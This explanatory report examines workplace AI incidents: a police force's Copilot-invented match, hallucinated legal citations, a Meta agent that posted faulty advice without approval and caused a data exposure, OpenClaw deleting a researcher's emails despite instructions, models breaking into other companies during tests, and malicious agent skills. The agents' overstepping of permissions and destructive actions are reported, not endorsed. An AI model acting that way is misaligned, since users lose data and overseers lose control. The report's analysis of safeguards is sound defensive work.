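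The Home Affairs Committee accepted that Guildford had not intended to mislead it. It had seen evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised, and that neither he nor the assistant chief constable who appeared with him had known of it at first. But others in the force knew by 6 January, and MPs had raised the subject of AI five weeks earlier. The Committee accused Guildford of "a remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

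The Google explanation was partly true. Guildford wrote that the force's dedicated football officer had run a Google search and the manager had run the Copilot search. Whoever prepared the chief constable's note may have found the officer who used Google and looked no further. By then, Google was placing AI-written summaries above many of its results, so even a correct report of a Google search would not have ruled out AI.

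Guildford's statement "We do not use AI" may have fairly described what the force had authorised, but he offered it as a description of what its staff did. This closely fits Hollnagel's distinction between work as imagined and work as done. Senior managers learn what happens in an organisation mostly from approvals, records and what staff tell them. Unauthorised use produces no approval and often no record, and the person responsible may expect punishment for mentioning it. Managers are therefore most likely to be wrong about activities they have not permitted, and they can repeat the mistake to a regulator or a parliament in good faith.

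Guildford told Cooke's inspectors that the force had not used AI to prepare the paper, but another interviewee said the match came from Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination". Asking one person about a specific sentence worked better than the Victorian department's mass email.

Poor records also made the affair harder to reconstruct. The officer who spoke to the Dutch police typed up his handwritten notes eight days later and did not keep the originals. Neither Guildford nor the Committee has published the manager's question to Copilot or its reply, or said which version of Copilot the manager used and through what account. It is therefore unclear whether the manager used an unapproved tool or used an approved one in an unapproved way.

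Microsoft said that it could not reproduce the result, but this is weak evidence against the police account. An AI assistant can answer the same question differently each time, and both the model and the web pages it draws on may have changed in the four months between the search and Guildford's admission. Only a saved copy of the conversation would show for certain what Copilot produced.

### The misconduct investigation

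Guildford retired in January, and the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog for England and Wales, began an investigation the same month. On 26 August, the IOPC (2026) said that Guildford, another senior officer and a staff member may have committed gross misconduct. It is investigating two other senior officers for possible misconduct. The watchdog has not yet decided whether any of the five has a case to answer.

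The staff member is alleged to have taken inaccurate information from AI searches and then done nothing to help keep it out of briefings. The watchdog suspects that Guildford failed to scrutinise the paper of 24 October. In its update, the watchdog says this paper "underpinned" the ban, although the group had decided on the ban eight days earlier.

An investigation like this may discourage other staff from talking openly about their own use of AI, because they can see that a colleague could lose their career over a Copilot search. But the allegation also covers failing to correct the error, so someone who finds a mistake early has a reason to report it before it spreads.

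West Midlands Police has since barred AI from similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). In its final report in September, the inspectorate recommended that chief constables put strong quality checks on any intelligence product made with AI. It also wants members of safety advisory groups to declare when they have used AI and to have a person verify the output. The next reader would then know which sentences need checking, provided the writer is willing to declare the use of AI. MPs announced on 25 November that they would examine police use of new technology more widely, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026). Forces already use AI to triage non-emergency calls and take notes.

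### Invented citations in court

Nobody counts the false statements that AI introduces into police documents. Court decisions give a better idea of scale, because judges often put it in writing when they find that someone has cited a case that does not exist.

The first famous example was *Mata v. Avianca*, in New York in 2023. Roberto Mata was suing an airline over an injury from a serving cart, and his lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions. One of Mata's lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and accepted its answer that it was. In June, the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm.

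The publicity did not stop the practice. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a public database of court decisions that deal with hallucinated material, mostly invented citations. By late 2025 it held several hundred decisions from many countries, and it has kept growing. Many of the people responsible were representing themselves, but professional lawyers appear in it regularly. The database leaves out invented citations that no judge noticed, and some of the growth may be due to judges looking harder. It also doesn't measure what share of all court filings contain such errors.

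The error recurs partly because a general warning does not help anyone spot a particular false sentence. AI companies advise users to check what their products write, and most lawyers had probably heard of the New York case within a year or two. But a hallucinated citation has the same form as a real one, and the invented West Ham match likewise looked like a real fixture.

Checking also seems pointless most of the time. Suppose one in 100 of a chatbot's statements is false. A user who carefully checks 50 of them has about a 61 percent chance of finding nothing wrong, and may reasonably decide to stop. The next 500 statements will then contain about five errors that nobody looks for. If the chatbot improves until only one statement in 1,000 is false, there will be far fewer errors. But the chance of finding none in the first 50 rises to 95 percent, so more people will stop checking.

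Many users also mistake these tools for search engines, as Mata's lawyer did. The mistake is easier to make with Copilot because it does search the web. A search engine that finds no match usually returns either nothing useful or something obviously irrelevant, but a language model may produce a plausible answer. A user who asks when a team last played in Britain may not consider that the answer could be made up.

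Often one person uses the chatbot and another signs the document. A junior lawyer gives a brief to a senior lawyer to sign, much as the intelligence manager gave a result to the gold meeting. In both cases, each side may assume that the other has checked the source.

In court, the other side has lawyers with the time and a motive to look up every citation. The safety advisory group had nobody in that role, and for most official documents no opponent is paid to find the mistakes. Invented facts may well go unnoticed for longer in those documents than in court filings.

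## An AI agent's advice and a data exposure at Meta

At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, an AI agent posted a wrong answer on a staff forum before anyone had agreed to share it, whereas the intelligence manager in Birmingham had chosen to email Copilot's invented match to a colleague. Another Meta employee followed the agent's advice, and for almost two hours in March 2026, staff could open company and user data that they had no permission to see.

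The agent was an approved, in-house tool, so this was not shadow AI. The unplanned part was the combination of two employees, a forum and an agent that could post there.

### Two hours in March

The Information, a technology news site, first reported the exposure, based on internal messages and an incident report. An employee had posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house agent to analyse it. The agent then posted its advice in the forum without the engineer's approval. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), only the engineer was supposed to see the reply.

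The person who had asked the question acted on the advice, setting off a chain of effects that opened internal systems to engineers who should not have had access, according to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*. That article summarizes a report by The Information. Most accounts put the exposure at just under two hours, though ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* puts it at more than two.

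Meta rated the incident Sev 1, its second-highest level. For comparison, *Teaching AI to Fight Fires* (Mitra, 2026) describes a Sev 0 at Meta in December 2024, when a configuration change disrupted the company's network in every region and engineers needed days to finish the recovery.

Nobody has published the question or the answer, but an invented example shows how advice can expose data. Suppose an employee asks why a program cannot read a table of customer records. The agent recommends giving access to a group of accounts whose name looks right, but the group includes several thousand engineers. As soon as the employee saves the change, all of them can open the table. Because the program now works, the employee has no reason to check who else has access.

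Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, said that "no user data was mishandled". Engadget also reports a source's claim that there was no evidence that anyone had used the access or made the data public. Clayton's statement doesn't cover company data or rule out that someone opened a user's record without misusing it. Under Verizon's strict definition, the event might not count as a breach.

Meta has not disclosed what the data was, how many employees could reach it, which agent was involved or what the company changed afterwards. The date is also uncertain. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* (2026) gives 18 March, but that seems to be when the news came out, since the first reports placed the event in the previous week. According to Ortutay's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026), Meta promised a report in August after one of its models hacked another company during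 a security test. It does not seem to have promised one on the forum incident.

### An agent that staff were free to use

Clayton described the agent to The Verge as "similar in nature to OpenClaw within a secure development environment". In February, OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had deleted a Meta safety researcher's emails although she had told it to ask first. A careful employer might well offer an in-house agent in a controlled environment as the safer alternative.

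Meta was also pressing its staff to use AI. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026) reports that in January its leaders had drawn up a plan for an "AI native" company in which agents would do much of the daily work. CTech's *Zuckerberg turns to AI to run Meta more efficiently*, citing The Wall Street Journal, describes employees using personal agents such as My Claw, which could read their chats and work files and contact colleagues. Small (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg Is Building an 'AI Chief of Staff'*, reports that employees' agents exchanged messages on an internal message board. No report identifies My Claw as the agent in the March incident, but a message from an agent was probably not unusual at Meta by then.

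There is no sign in the reports that the engineer used a personal account or broke a rule. Analysing a technical question seems an ordinary use of such an agent, so even "improvised use" is a poor description of what the engineer did. A scan for unapproved software would have found nothing, as in the housing office.

### What could have stopped it

The agent posted without approval, and it is not known what was supposed to prevent that. The software may have had an approval step that malfunctioned or that someone had switched off, or the engineer may just have expected the agent to ask. The Verge notes that the engineer may have planned to post the answer anyway. In that case, an approval step would have helped only if it had made the engineer check the advice first.

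Approval steps can also fail because of the permissions a user holds. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had an outage in December 2025 that involved its coding agent, Kiro. AWS told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. Meta would have had a firmer safeguard if its agent had been unable to post on the forum, however it interpreted a request.

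Clayton said that a disclaimer in the footer identified the reply as automated and that the asker's response in the thread showed they knew this. But the disclaimer didn't show whether an engineer had tested the answer or anyone had even read it. The asker might have assumed that the engineer had checked it, especially if it appeared under the engineer's name. The reports don't say whose name was on it. Meta's disclaimer disclosed the use of AI, but it did not provide the human check that the police inspectorate also wanted after the Birmingham affair.

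Clayton attributed the failure to how the engineer handled the advice, saying the exposure would not have happened "had the engineer that acted on that known better, or did other checks". The engineer followed wrong advice, and any checks they made did not catch the problem. But people ask technical questions because they don't know the answer, so they are poorly placed to judge whether a plausible reply is correct. They could still test the change on dummy data first or consult the team that owns the system. Whether the engineer tried either has not been made public.

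Another team at Meta has made that kind of checking easier. Mitra describes an agent that helps engineers investigate outages. Its first version gave confident recommendations on incomplete evidence, and engineers soon learned to ignore it. The team then required every conclusion to link to a specific data query and its result, and the agent gives no conclusion if it cannot provide that link. The agent's first guess at the cause is right only about 40 percent of the time, but an engineer can follow the links to check it before approving a fix. It is unclear whether the forum reply cited anything.

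Review of the access change may have mattered most, but it is the part of the incident about which the least is known. Engadget reports that, according to Meta's internal report, unspecified additional issues led to the breach. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) attributes a similar statement to an employee. The bad advice therefore does not seem to have been enough to cause the breach on its own. If Meta required a second person to approve the change, that person also missed the problem. If it did not, one employee could expose sensitive data through an honest mistake, whatever the source of the advice. The exposure was noticed within about two hours, but Meta has not explained how.

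Amazon has been more open about a similar case in its retail business, also made public in March. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, causing one of several outages on the shopping site. Amazon said that its systems had let the engineer's error have a "broader impact than it should have" and that it had since updated its guidance. It also called the cause "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own account of the advice. In the December outage at AWS, Futurism reports, the engineer had not needed a second person's approval. Amazon afterward introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

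### Whether a human colleague could have done the same

Clayton argued in defence that the agent took no technical action beyond posting advice, which The Verge notes a person could also have done. Amazon made a similar argument about Kiro, saying that "the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action".

The objection is right about the last step. An employee, not the agent, changed who could see the data, and Meta's systems would have responded the same way if a colleague had given the advice. A stronger review of access changes would have protected the company against bad advice from either source.

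The agent had more effect on how the advice reached the forum. The engineer had asked for an analysis and should have been able to read it before deciding whether to share it, but the agent posted it first. A colleague who isn't sure of an answer can say so or leave the question for somebody else. The Verge adds that a person might have tested the answer further. The asker might also have known which colleagues usually gave good advice on a particular system.

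Agents can also answer far more questions than people would. Suppose colleagues answer 40 of every 100 questions on a forum and get 5 percent wrong, giving two bad answers. An agent that answers all 100 and gets only 3 percent wrong gives three. Staff would be much better served, with 97 good answers instead of 38, but they would also have more chances to follow bad advice.

Meta's internal figures are inconclusive. InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026), relaying a Reuters investigation, reports that major technical incidents and possible data leaks at Meta rose by 40 percent and that the time employees spent fixing them rose by 70 percent. The internal documents also describe agents taking large-scale destructive actions that a person would be unlikely to take. This counts against the objection in general, though one wrong forum answer is not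 a large-scale destructive action. Changes to Meta's code rose by 220 percent in a year. If the 40 percent rise in incidents covers the same period, the number of incidents per code change fell by more than half.

A better test would compare how often employees cause an incident after following an agent's answer with how often they do after following a colleague's. Meta could probably make this comparison from its own records, but it has not published one.

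### Approving tools one at a time

Meta has not published its safety reviews of the forum, the agent or the systems that control access to data, but a sensible reviewer could plausibly have approved each of them. The forum would seem safe because the people who answer questions usually know something about the subject. The agent would seem safe because an engineer would read its analysis before using it, and the access system because the people allowed to change it would know what they were doing. In March, the agent's answer reached the forum without the engineer's approval, and the person who could change the access system relied on that answer.

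A company cannot realistically test every combination of tools in advance. If it approves 20 tools, there are 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three, without accounting for who will use them. A more practical approach is to start with a serious outcome, such as too many people gaining access to user data, and work backwards through the ways it could happen. One would be an employee following instructions from a forum, and a reviewer could then ask whether AI agents can post there as well as people.

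Meta had already published a rule about dangerous combinations of agent properties, the *Agents Rule of Two*, in October 2025, but it deals with a different problem, *prompt injection*, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read. According to the rule, as reproduced in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two*, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of three abilities within one session: processing untrustworthy inputs, reaching sensitive systems or private data, and changing something or communicating externally.

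It is unclear whether the forum agent complied with the rule. If a colleague's question counts as trustworthy, the agent had at most two of the properties and needed no supervision. If it does not, the agent may have had all three, and a person should have been supervising it. In either case, the rule covers what an agent can do in one session, and an employee made the harmful change at Meta afterwards. No attacker was involved. Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company and so has a product to sell, told ITPro that the agent "just needed a human to trust its output". He called this a different threat model from the one most organisations plan for.

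Harmless-looking parts can combine in the same way in consumer software. In Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026), a Meta employee says Muse, the company's consumer agent, unexpectedly reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A colleague found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. Signal encrypts messages as they travel between phones, but a notification can display the text once it arrives, and another app may be able to read that notification.

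Ars Technica (2026), in *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off...*, reports that an Amazon briefing note on the retail outages listed "novel GenAI usage" without fully established safeguards as a contributing factor. According to Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026), the executive in charge promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shopping site. Amazon denies having introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

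Meta is an AI lab as well as an employer, so it cannot attribute the incident to a customer whose working habits it had no way of knowing. The agent may have run on another lab's model, as one popular internal tool at Meta did, but Meta still controlled the forum, the agent's permissions and the access system. Even within the same company, however, the people who build a tool may not know how others will use it, as the designers of the circuit-board machines found.

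## Agents and tools that employees install or build themselves

Meta chose the agent that posted on its staff forum and decided what the agent could access. When employees install their own agents or use AI to build their own tools, they make those decisions for their employer, often without realizing it.

### What an agent leaves behind

Suppose the clerk in the invented housing office gets tired of pasting letters into a chatbot, so she installs an agent on her office laptop and asks it to sort the new letters at seven every morning. The agent writes a short script, adds it to the laptop's scheduled jobs and saves a key that gives the script access to the shared mailbox. Six months later she transfers to the parking department and takes the laptop with her. The chatbot would have stopped sorting letters when she stopped pasting them in, but the script keeps running, and her successor assumes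 that the council set it up.

An agent on an employee's own computer acts with the employee's permissions, so it can reach whatever files and accounts the employee has made available. It can also make changes that outlast the session, including scheduled tasks, altered settings and tools that stay approved indefinitely. Microsoft (2026) advises companies to control accounts, actions and lasting changes separately.

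Many agents also rely on connectors. One common kind follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that gives an agent access to another system, such as a database or a calendar. A local server runs with the user's account permissions.

When a company buys a hosted assistant, the supplier manages the software and its updates. Microsoft points out that the company takes on this responsibility when an agent runs on its own machines. The company is responsible even if it doesn't know about the agent.

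### OpenClaw at work

The best-known agent of this kind is OpenClaw, an open-source program by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. It runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. It can answer email, manage a calendar, browse the web and run commands. Users extend it with "skills", packages of code that they often get from a public registry called ClawHub. The project was first called Clawdbot, then Moltbot, and has been called OpenClaw since 29 January 2026.

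Employees had already brought it to work by then. Token Security, which sells software for controlling agents, searched for less than a week and found employees actively using it at 22 percent of its customers, according to *The Clawdbot (Moltbot) Enterprise AI Risk* (Balilti, 2026). *Shadow AI assistant Clawdbot raises workplace risks* (Tarre, 2026) reported the figure on the day of the final name change. The figure is a share of companies, not employees, so a firm with thousands of staff is included even if only one programmer uses the tool. Token Security's customers may also employ more programmers than most firms.

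Some employers reacted to OpenClaw within days. *AI Freely Controls Computers* (Seo, 2026) reports that three South Korean technology companies had restricted it by 8 February: Kakao, Danggeun and Naver, whose transcription app had featured in one of the Samsung leaks. Kakao said it was protecting its information assets. Meta also banned OpenClaw, over fears of privacy breaches and unpredictable behaviour, according to the OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026).

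In March, Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, warned staff against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Some employees were also barred from having it on personal phones that used the company's network, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). Reuters reported that several local governments in China's technology hubs were promoting OpenClaw at the same time, which may have confused staff.

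Microsoft recommended treating OpenClaw as untrusted code with lasting access to a user's accounts, and keeping it off ordinary work computers. In one attack Microsoft describes, someone publishes a malicious skill on ClawHub, and an employee installs it because it looks useful. The skill copies the agent's saved keys and edits its standing instructions. The attacker can then use those keys to read mail or files, which looks to a security team like the employee's normal automation. Microsoft sells the monitoring products it recommends against such attacks, but malicious skills had already appeared in public registries.

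Data can also leak without an attacker. Balilti imagines an employee who connects the agent to the company's Slack workspace from a personal laptop, then asks it by WhatsApp for last quarter's revenue. The agent searches Slack and sends back the figure. The employee was entitled to see it, but it is now in a consumer messaging app, and the company's leak-detection software could not have detected the transfer. Balilti also reports that the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels on the internet with no password, and that anyone who came across one could read the owner's keys and conversations.

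Much of the danger of OpenClaw comes from what people like about it. "The only rule is that it has no rules," Ben Seri of the security company Zafran told Fortune (2026). Singapore's authorities accepted that people would experiment and published advice on doing it safely. The CSA's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* repeats a statement from a government case study that giving the agent broader abilities "should be an intentional decision", not the result of unexamined default settings. The clerk meant to have her letters sorted but probably never thought about the saved key.

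### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, connected the AI agent OpenClaw to her email and told it to confirm before acting. Fortune (2026) reports that it started deleting messages anyway, and that she wrote about "watching it speedrun deleting your inbox". According to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), her attempts to stop it remotely failed and she had to intervene physically. The OECD puts the loss at hundreds of emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete them.

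Yue suspected the inbox was too big. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session fills the window, the agent compresses the earlier text to continue. If the compressed version leaves out "confirm before acting", the model no longer has the rule. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had already removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, though she thought she might have missed something.

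Her rule was only a sentence in the agent's working text, so the agent could lose it. If she had given the agent permission only to read her mail, the mail service would have blocked every deletion, even after the rule was lost. Few people have thought harder than she has about how such systems go wrong, so teaching employees to write clearer instructions is unlikely to be enough. The case is good evidence of how an agent can fail, but weaker evidence of harm to an employer, because it isn't clear whether the inbox had anything to do with her job.

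Other incidents at work have mostly involved agents that employers had approved or tools that AI had helped to write. In the AWS outage of December 2025, the agent deleted and recreated a live environment, taking it down for 13 hours, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026). Corvin reported in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (September 2026) that coding agents had left more than 13,000 images in public code repositories, some of them showing customer records or unreleased features. A coding agent may take a screenshot to check that a page looks right. If it saves the image in the project folder, a programmer can unknowingly publish it with the code.

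### Applications built without a programmer

Employees can also build an application with AI without installing anything. They describe what they want, upload the necessary files and receive a working website, a practice known as *vibe coding*. The code goes online without the review a software team would normally give it, and the employer may have no record of the site.

In November 2026, the security company Pluto Security examined ChatGPT Sites, a feature that builds and publishes such applications. Its most serious finds included a Fortune 500 company's sales dashboard that anyone on the internet could open, according to Antipov (2026), in *Программистов сократить, ChatGPT раздать менеджерам. Что могло пойти не так?*. The dashboard gave names, dates and results for 207 meetings with potential customers, including finance directors and chief physicians, and showed how well individual salespeople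 were doing. The owner restricted access after the researchers got in touch. Other sites exposed 1,185 quotes from a logistics company, a European retailer's unannounced plans to close shops, and the phone numbers and birthdays of people in a housing complex.

Pluto confirmed leaks at 27 organisations by hand. It had collected 16,666 sites in ten minutes, and 77 percent of them opened without a login. This percentage is not a reliable estimate for ChatGPT Sites as a whole, because the researchers found the sites through sources such as search engines and web archives, where private sites seldom appear. Many of the open sites were presumably meant to be public. New sites are private by default, so somebody probably chose to make the sales dashboard public, perhaps because that was the easiest way to share it with colleagues.

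Some sites had a home-made login page that sent the confidential data to the visitor's browser along with the login form, then hid the data until the visitor typed a password. Anyone who looked at the page's code could read all of the data without the password. The employee who built such a page would have seen the data appear only after entering the password, and concluded that the login worked.

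Nobody has publicly identified the dashboard's builder, who may have been a programmer in a hurry. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is a clearer case because its founder says he wrote none of its code. The security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change everything in its database, including 1.5 million access tokens and 35,000 email addresses, according to *AI批量造App，也在批量埋雷* (wiwi, 2026). An outsider could have posted as any agent on the site. Microsoft warns that one malicious Moltbook post could reach many agents that read the site on a schedule, so this mistake could have affected other people's employers too. The founder was launching his own product, but an employee with the same tools could easily misconfigure a database in the same way.

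Another security company, Red Access, came across the problem in May while researching shadow AI for its customers. It counted 380,000 publicly accessible applications and other items built with four popular tools, and judged that about 5,000, or 1.3 percent, contained sensitive corporate data. Axios checked several of these for *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), including ones that contained a Brazilian bank's internal financial information and a British cabinet supplier's unredacted conversations with customers.

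The toolmakers objected. Amjad Masad, who runs Replit, said that users choose whether an app is public and can change the setting with one click. Base44 said that Red Access had withheld the addresses it needed to investigate, and that the owners of two of the apps had made them public on purpose. A public page is not a flaw in the platform, but some of these tools made apps public unless the user changed a setting, and a sales manager building a first app may not know the setting exists. Dor Zvi, the head of Red Access, told Axios that his mother builds apps with one of the tools and that he doesn't expect her to think about access controls. A private default would help people like her, although the ChatGPT Sites cases show that some users will still publish things they shouldn't.

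Skipping checks on code can cause the same harm no matter who asked for the code. In October, *Singapore's First AI Data Breach Exposes 95,000 Emails* (Jungco, 2026) attributed the exposure of more than 95,000 customer emails to AI-generated code that went live without adequate testing.

### A model of tools that make more tools

Canale and Soulis argue that agents will make shadow IT grow faster than any earlier technology did. They call the things an agent leaves behind, such as scripts, automations and MCP servers, *artifacts*. Ordinary shadow IT levels off because employees adopt tools that somebody else made, and each month the organisation removes some of them or people stop using them. With agents, employees can create new artifacts with almost no effort, and some artifacts can call a model and create more.

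The model follows the number of unapproved artifacts from one month to the next:

*X*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ + σφ)*X*ₜ + ρ*A*ₜ

The table defines the symbols and gives values for two invented firms, each with 1,000 employees who all use unapproved agents. The rates are similar to those Canale and Soulis chose for their own illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Firm above the threshold | Firm below the threshold |
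|---|---|---|---|
| *X*ₜ | Unapproved artifacts in month *t* | 2,000 at the start | 2,000 at the start |
| *A*ₜ | Employees using an unapproved agent in month *t* | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| ρ | Artifacts created per agent user per month | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| φ | Share of artifacts that can create others | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| σ | New artifacts from each of those per month | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| δ | Share of artifacts removed or abandoned per month | 0.05 | 0.15 |
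| 1 − δ + σφ | Growth factor | 1.05 | 0.95 |

In the first month, employees at each firm create 500 artifacts with their agents. Each firm already has 2,000 artifacts, and the 400 of these that can create others add 200 more. The first firm loses 5 percent of its original 2,000, or 100, and ends the month with 2,600. The second loses 15 percent, or 300, and ends with 2,400.

The firms look much alike at this point. After a year, the first firm has about 11,550 artifacts and the second about 5,680. After five years, the first has more than 214,000, while the second is approaching a ceiling of 10,000. The firms differ in whether σφ, the rate at which artifacts reproduce, exceeds δ, the rate at which they disappear. When it does, the stock grows exponentially even if the firm never hires anyone else.

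Canale and Soulis present this as an argument, not a measurement. They chose the numbers to show how the model behaves and do not claim any organisation is above the threshold. They know of no measurement of σ. The model also has no built-in limits, whereas a real firm would run short of attention, computing budget and useful tasks long before it had 214 artifacts per employee.

Their evidence that tools have become cheap to make is better, though indirect. They cite a 2026 McKinsey survey in which almost one in three respondents worked somewhere that had decided against buying software because coding agents could build an equivalent in-house. Those were presumably official projects, but an employee with a small, tedious task can also use a coding agent to build a tool for it.

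The value of δ could easily be much higher than in either invented firm. A script that renames last month's invoices is needed only once, and its owner may delete or forget it the same day. Artifacts that call a model usually need a paid account, so cancelling a subscription could stop many of them at once. Canale and Soulis have also built a detector for unapproved agents, which gives them a reason to stress what organisations fail to find.

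The more modest half of the argument doesn't depend on exponential growth. Even if no artifact in the second firm ever created another, its employees would still end up with about 3,300 unapproved tools, or more than three each. Most would probably be harmless, but someone would still have to know which ones had access to the mailbox.

### Counting agents on work machines

Most of the available counts cover software developers. Canale and Soulis cite vendor figures from nearly 10,000 developer environments, where 50.8 percent of developers had at least one MCP server installed and 43 percent ran two or more AI coding environments. The same vendor, which sells tools for discovering AI inside companies, reports that security teams see roughly a third of what their organisation uses. An MCP server can be installed without an active agent, and the employer may have approved it, although the vendor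 found some that were missing from the official inventory.

There is better evidence that agents increasingly make changes as well as look things up. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis of 177,436 agent tools, which found that tools that take actions, such as altering a file, rose from 27 to 65 percent of use in little more than a year. The analysis covers both approved and unapproved use.

Any count also depends on what a company looks for. Canale and Soulis sort the agents found on Windows computers into nine classes. Five are recognisable products:

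- coding agents that run from a command line, such as Claude Code
- desktop agents
- code editors built around AI
- AI assistants inside ordinary code editors
- browsers and browser extensions that can act for the user

Three more classes provide parts for agents: programs that run a model on the employee's laptop, frameworks for building agents, and supporting software such as MCP servers. The last class is home-made agents, which may be a few dozen lines of code that call a model and run commands.

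They also distinguish six kinds of trace: the program's identity, its behaviour while running, its network connections, its installation, its configuration files and Windows' own record of what has run. A scan can recognise a commercial product by its name and publisher, but a home-made agent has neither, and it runs inside a general-purpose program such as Python that developers use all day. The clerk's script might run for ten seconds every morning, so a scan at noon would probably miss it unless it had left something in a configuration file.

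By contrast, nobody had reported an unapproved agent by April 2026 in the CSIRO interviews at Australian infrastructure operators. The finding deserves some weight, even though the interviews began before OpenClaw became popular. These operators are cautious and regulated, so hardly anyone at a water company could have a connector installed even if half of all developers did.

The finding may also become outdated quickly. Canale and Soulis note that Stack Overflow's survey of developers described agents as "not yet mainstream" in 2025 and named market leaders a year later.

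Publicly documented harm is still modest compared with the warnings. Cases in which an employee's own agent clearly damaged an employer are hard to find, and in the best-known OpenClaw failure, one researcher lost some emails. The confirmed leaks of company data came mainly from websites and code repositories. This may partly reflect what outsiders can see. A security company can find an open dashboard with a search engine, but only the employer can find out what an agent did on a laptop.

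## What AI labs' risk frameworks cover

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind make many of the models that employees improvise with, and all three publish frontier safety frameworks. None of these frameworks covers an office worker's honest mistake with a chatbot. Anthropic and OpenAI say they address lesser harms elsewhere, so a fair assessment of what the labs foresaw must also consider their usage policies and warnings to customers.

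### Three labs with similar lists

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* reached version 3.4 in July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version, and the company wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy new laws in California and the European Union. Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025.

| Framework | Risks covered | Rule for including a risk |
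|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Known types of chemical and biological weapons; new types; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research in key fields | Harm as severe as an existential threat or the destabilisation of global systems |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical capabilities; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Five tests, including harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
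| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Foreseeable severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | A route to severe harm, from which the lab works out the least capability a model would need |

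A *misaligned* model pursues goals its makers did not intend. OpenAI is researching five further capabilities that do not yet pass its tests, such as working for long periods without human direction.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) explains why its list of threats is so short. The company prioritizes threats that are highly likely and could do great damage, that AI clearly makes worse, and that look realistic given history. It also considers how hard a threat would be to spot early. Anthropic believes that studying a few risks closely produces better safeguards than analyzing many thinly, and that some of those safeguards will also help against other risks.

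The honest mistakes covered in that report are mostly the model's. Anthropic lists "innocent mistakes" in high-stakes settings among the reasons an AI system might do serious damage, for instance by distorting the results of safety research. Anthropic also acknowledges that most of its staff who use Claude Code, its coding agent, let it change code without approving each change. When the agent asks permission to run a command, human review seems weak even against simple tricks, probably because reviewers almost never find anything malicious. Anthropic can evidently include well-meaning employees in a threat model when they are its own and the outcome it has in mind is severe.

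Anthropic admits that it knows less about how other organisations use its models than about its own use. In its next *Risk Report* (August 2026), it argues that misaligned models are less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use than through use inside the company. That is a reason to examine internal use first, at least for catastrophic risks.

According to Anthropic's public log of revisions to its policy (Anthropic, 2026), the updates from February to May 2026 changed thresholds, reporting and outside review but still added no category for everyday harm. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes features that such policies share across companies, including full testing of a model's capabilities, a timetable for those tests and conditions for halting development. All of these features are based on what a model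 can do, and none requires a lab to find out how office workers use it.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and the company is replacing it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI announced the rewrite on 18 August. During testing, one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Separately, OpenAI had found that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the framework's highest level of hacking ability, as it also explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

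OpenAI was still using the old thresholds on 1 September, when it placed Astra at that highest level in *Path to Astra*. Four weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it said it was working on a framework to codify its safety practices for training. No replacement for the Preparedness Framework seems to have appeared by early December.

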